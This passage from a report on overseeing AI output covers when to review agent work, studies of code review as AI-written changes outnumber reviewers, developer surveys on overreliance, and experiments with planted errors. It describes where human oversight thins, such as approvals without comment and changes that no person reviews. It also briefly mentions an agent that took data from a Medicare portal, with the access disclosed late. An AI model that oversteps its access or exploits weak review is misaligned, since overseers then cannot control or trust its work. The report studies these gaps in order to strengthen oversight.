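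The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Assistants trained with it served users' goals better than assistants trained on immediate ratings, and tests with human participants supported this. The evaluators during training were AI models, so the experiments are better evidence of the value of the extra information than of how well people use it.

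Hindsight helps only if the consequences of an error become visible. A wrong product feature has visible consequences, but a silent defect may cause no noticeable trouble for years, and a simulation will reveal it only if the model that writes the simulation accounts for the problem. Knowing the outcome can also make a reviewer unfair. She might mark an agent's choice of supplier as an error because the supplier delivered late, even though it was the most reliable option on the evidence available at the time.

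### When waiting is worth its cost

Whether to review now or later depends on how much more the reviewer will be able to see later and how much harm the delay will do. In an invented example, 5% of outputs are faulty and a review takes 4 minutes. A reviewer who checks immediately catches half of the faulty outputs, and each takes 10 minutes to fix. If she waits until some consequences are visible, she catches 80%, but each takes longer to fix. Each faulty output she never catches results in 600 minutes of lost time. She could also check everything immediately, then later recheck whatever passed, which catches 80% in total.

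The table gives the average cost per output in minutes, including the time spent on reviews.

| Extra repair time if she waits | Review now | Review later | Review now and again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 19.3 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| 200 minutes | 19.3 | 18.4 | 17.3 |
| 400 minutes | 19.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Waiting to review is better when errors are easy to undo. A draft report can sit in a folder for a week without harm, and the reviewer may meanwhile learn something that exposes a mistake. Immediate review is better when damage grows quickly, as it does when an agent is still sending refunds. Cases in between are worth reviewing twice. If nobody can undo an action, the extra repair time has no upper limit, so the only sensible time to review it is beforehand.

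People can sometimes decide to stop something before they have worked out what went wrong. OpenAI had good reason to spend August working out what its agent had taken from the Medicare portal, and its account was still changing in September. But to take the portal offline, Services Australia only needed to know that there was a way in, and OpenAI could have told it that 29 days earlier.

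## What happened to review in software teams

Software companies provide the largest field test of these tools. Their systems record every code change, who reviewed it, what the reviewer wrote and whether anyone later undid it. Researchers can therefore see what happens to review when output suddenly grows. But the records don't show which changes were faulty, as an experiment with planted errors would.

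### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by accepted code changes per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

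Ten months after the announcement, output per developer had roughly doubled. The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares and the 3.1-fold growth, assuming that both cover the same period. The shares are rounded, so the numbers don't add up exactly.

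| Code changes with | Earlier share | Latest share | Number, as 100 changes become 310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 → 211 |
| A written comment from that person | 39% | 21% | 39 → 65 |
| Approval by a person without comment | 50% | 50% | 50 → 155 |
| No review by a person | 11% | 32% | 11 → 99 |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% | 19 → 260 |

People reviewed more changes, but most of the increase was in approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a sound change carefully and have nothing to say about it, but these figures provide no evidence that AI tools let the typical reviewer examine more changes in depth.

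The 2.0-fold increase in load also seems to include changes that no person reviewed, because it is close to the growth in all changes divided by the growth in reviewers. Counting only human-reviewed changes gives an increase of about 1.6-fold.

### Shorter waits without faster reviews

The queue model in the previous section predicts that waits grow sharply as arrivals approach capacity, and this company's waits did grow. For each change, He and colleagues tracked the time from the developer's first saved work until the change was accepted or closed. The 90th percentile, which one change in ten exceeds, peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026.

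For changes that received a written comment from a person, however, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slow queue. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing each change faster. Some of this was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

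AI-written changes also took longer once a person had started reviewing them. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance and drew 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The labeled changes weren't chosen at random, so they may have been harder in ways that size doesn't reflect.

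### What reverts can't show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. One might expect that share to rise if less human review had let many more errors through. The researchers estimate that, at a typical developer's level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The share of changes that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%.

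He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of submitting an AI-written change, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same code repository, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin, because they were busier. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say it can't rule out harm to quality.

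A revert happens only if somebody notices the error and then decides that undoing the whole change is the best way to deal with it:

reverts per 1,000 changes = escaped errors per 1,000 × share noticed so far × share of those fixed by reverting

The revert rate can stay the same even if twice as many errors escape review. If 30 errors per 1,000 changes escape, and developers notice 40% of them and revert half of those, there are 6 reverts. If 60 errors escape and developers still notice 40%, but revert only a quarter of those because an AI can write a quick patch instead, there are again 6 reverts. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that quick AI-written patches make reverts less common.

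The check on later repairs has similar gaps, because it counted only fixes by the same author within 14 days. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, faster than changes in general. These fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had time for before, or new faults in AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. They also identified fixes by the titles of changes, and AI tools may describe the same work differently in those titles.

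### Public projects at 224 organisations

One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They mainly propose that independent auditors ask AI researchers to explain their own work, and that a failed audit halt any release that depends on that work. To show why this might be needed, they measured how often someone other than its author reviewed each accepted change within eight weeks.

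Changes were counted as AI-written if they carried a trace such as a tool's signature. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted changes did. The true share is certainly higher because many tools leave no trace, so the "no trace" group also contains AI-written code.

The bottom row and the first two columns count every change equally. The bottom row is calculated from the published counts.

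| Accepted changes reviewed by a person | January 2024 | June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Trace of AI | none found | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Highest-volume accounts | 44.2% | 19.8% | 43.9% |
| All changes | 76% | 68% | |

Over the nine months to June 2026, the review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other changes. But the gap disappears in the last column, which weights each project's review rate by its number of regular contributors.

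An invented case shows how this can happen. Two projects each accept 100 AI-written changes. One has ten contributors and reviews 80 of the changes, while the other has two contributors and reviews 50. The review rate is 65% if every change counts equally, but 75% if each project is weighted by its number of contributors. The gap in the real data seems to come from projects that accept many AI-written changes per contributor. In the project where a typical contributor works, people review AI-written changes about as often as other changes. The weighted rate is better for judging whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently, and the unweighted rate is better for judging how much code enters public software without a person's review.

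The "highest-volume accounts" are 42 accounts that had 300 or more changes accepted in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators, but they defined the group by volume alone and draw no conclusion about its use of AI. Some are probably people running many agents at once, as the name suggests. Thirteen of the accounts were already active in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and people reviewed only about half of the group's changes then. In projects that were active throughout the study, the group's review rate in June 2026 was 43.6%, so much of the fall to 19.8% comes from projects that were new or had become busier.

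These few accounts explain nearly all of the overall decline. With them excluded, people reviewed 77% of changes in both January 2024 and June 2026, but their share of accepted changes grew from about 5% to 15%.

Even where review remained as common, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. For changes without a trace of AI, human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code fell from about 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026, when the figure for changes with a trace was 1.4. Most of this fall happened because each change contained much more code, some of it in generated files that nobody would normally read. Comments per reviewed change fell less, from about 1.4 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, with or without a trace of AI.

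Other researchers have measured effort by the number of exchanges between reviewer and author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds, perhaps because the company's authors and reviewers already knew each other and the code. Rahman and colleagues also describe work by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated changes get no review, and that people who do take part are often steering the agent instead of independently checking its code. Counting human participation can therefore overstate how much checking goes on.

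### What developers say they do

Records show that someone approved a change, but not how they decided to. Surveys and interviews help explain the decision, though they depend on people's own accounts.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and analysed 2,590 survey responses, about 9% of the people they contacted. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. They reported using it in these ways:

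| Use of AI in review | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding a change and guiding the review | 79% |
| Discussing comments to refine or understand them | 67% |
| Drafting comments and choosing which to post | 46% |
| Drafting comments and editing them before posting | 39% |
| Checking that authors dealt with earlier comments | 34% |
| Posting AI comments automatically, as they are | 23% |
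| Deciding which changes to review first | 13% |

Respondents most commonly used AI as a guide to the code, and relatively few used it to decide what to review. 78% said AI improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

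Compared with the time before AI-written code, 47% of respondents said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Among those who answered questions about AI review, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The developers suggested remedies for most of their problems with AI review, such as giving the AI each team's own rules, but they suggested none for overreliance.

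The remedy for overload that respondents most often rated as helpful was having authors check their own changes before requesting review. This moves some of the work to someone who should already know what the code is for. It works less well if the author never read the code, and respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain their changes.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes how developers check the agents they run themselves. Its researchers interviewed 17 experienced users in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one company. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They preferred to agree a plan with it, give it small tasks and check the result, and they took several shortcuts:

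- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to him. A review like his would look the same in the records as an expert's.

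The shortcuts save time, and the developers had reasons for them. For example, each time an agent corrected something, they felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. But experiments described earlier found serious errors even when plans were sensible and tests passed. The developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews are over a year old, and people now give agents longer tasks, so these habits may have changed.

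### Three explanations for the stable revert rate

At the company that He and colleagues studied, humans reviewed a smaller share of changes, yet the available measures of quality barely changed. One explanation is that AI review took over the work. One of the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested, which used a model from closer to the period of this study, identified 47.7% of known bugs. If the company's AI reviewer did as well and covered 84% of changes, it would have flagged about 40% of such bugs. That could easily outweigh the loss of some human review if developers acted on the comments.

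People may also have caught few errors before the surge, when they approved half of the changes without writing anything. Such an approval removes no errors unless the reviewer spoke to the author some other way. At most 39% of changes got a comment that could have led to a correction, and many comments must have concerned style or design. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite research by McIntosh and colleagues (2014) in which participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release. This is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that human review achieves almost nothing.

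Finally, the errors may be in the code but not yet have surfaced. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, and the study ended in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but introduced a new one in how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after accepting the fix.

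All three could be partly true. The AI may also have written fewer faults than people would have, or the company may have skipped human review mainly on changes that were safe anyway. In either case, the stable revert rate would be weak evidence of how well anyone reviews.

### Data that would tell them apart

A company could learn a good deal from its own records by tracing each defect to the change that introduced it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to analyse defects by severity, by time to discovery and by how much human and automated review the change had received. The company should compare changes at the same age, for instance by counting the defects found within 180 days of acceptance. Otherwise, older code will look worse because its errors have had longer to appear. If defects per change rise in the months when human review fell, errors were going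 unnoticed.

These records would still omit every defect that nobody has found. They also wouldn't separate the effect of a review from the riskiness of the change, since people presumably review risky changes most closely. The company could avoid both problems with an experiment that randomly assigns changes to different kinds of review. Experts would then examine every change closely before release and count the errors that the assigned review had missed.

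The table gives an invented result for each explanation, assuming that 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty.

| Errors missed per 1,000 changes | AI review works | People caught little | Errors haven't surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Review by a person only | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Review by an AI only | 25 | 45 | 40 |

If AI review works, it misses no more errors than a person does. If people caught few errors, dropping their review lets few more through, whether or not the AI does any better. If people catch far more than the AI, replacing them must have let more errors through, and a stable revert rate means that many of those errors are still hidden. The company could also use the row without review to measure how many errors the code contains before review, and check whether AI-written changes contain more or fewer than human-written ones.

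The experiment would need about 2,200 changes in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing 25 missed errors per 1,000 changes from 40. If an expert spends half an hour on each change, that is 1,100 hours per group.

Planting errors would greatly reduce the number of changes the test needs. In the last column, a person catches half of the faulty changes and the AI catches a fifth. If every change in the test contains a known error, about 36 changes per group are enough to detect a difference that large. The researchers could mix these changes into each reviewer's ordinary work so that faults remain rare. But the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and nobody can be sure what real ones look like without examining some of the code that reviewers passed.
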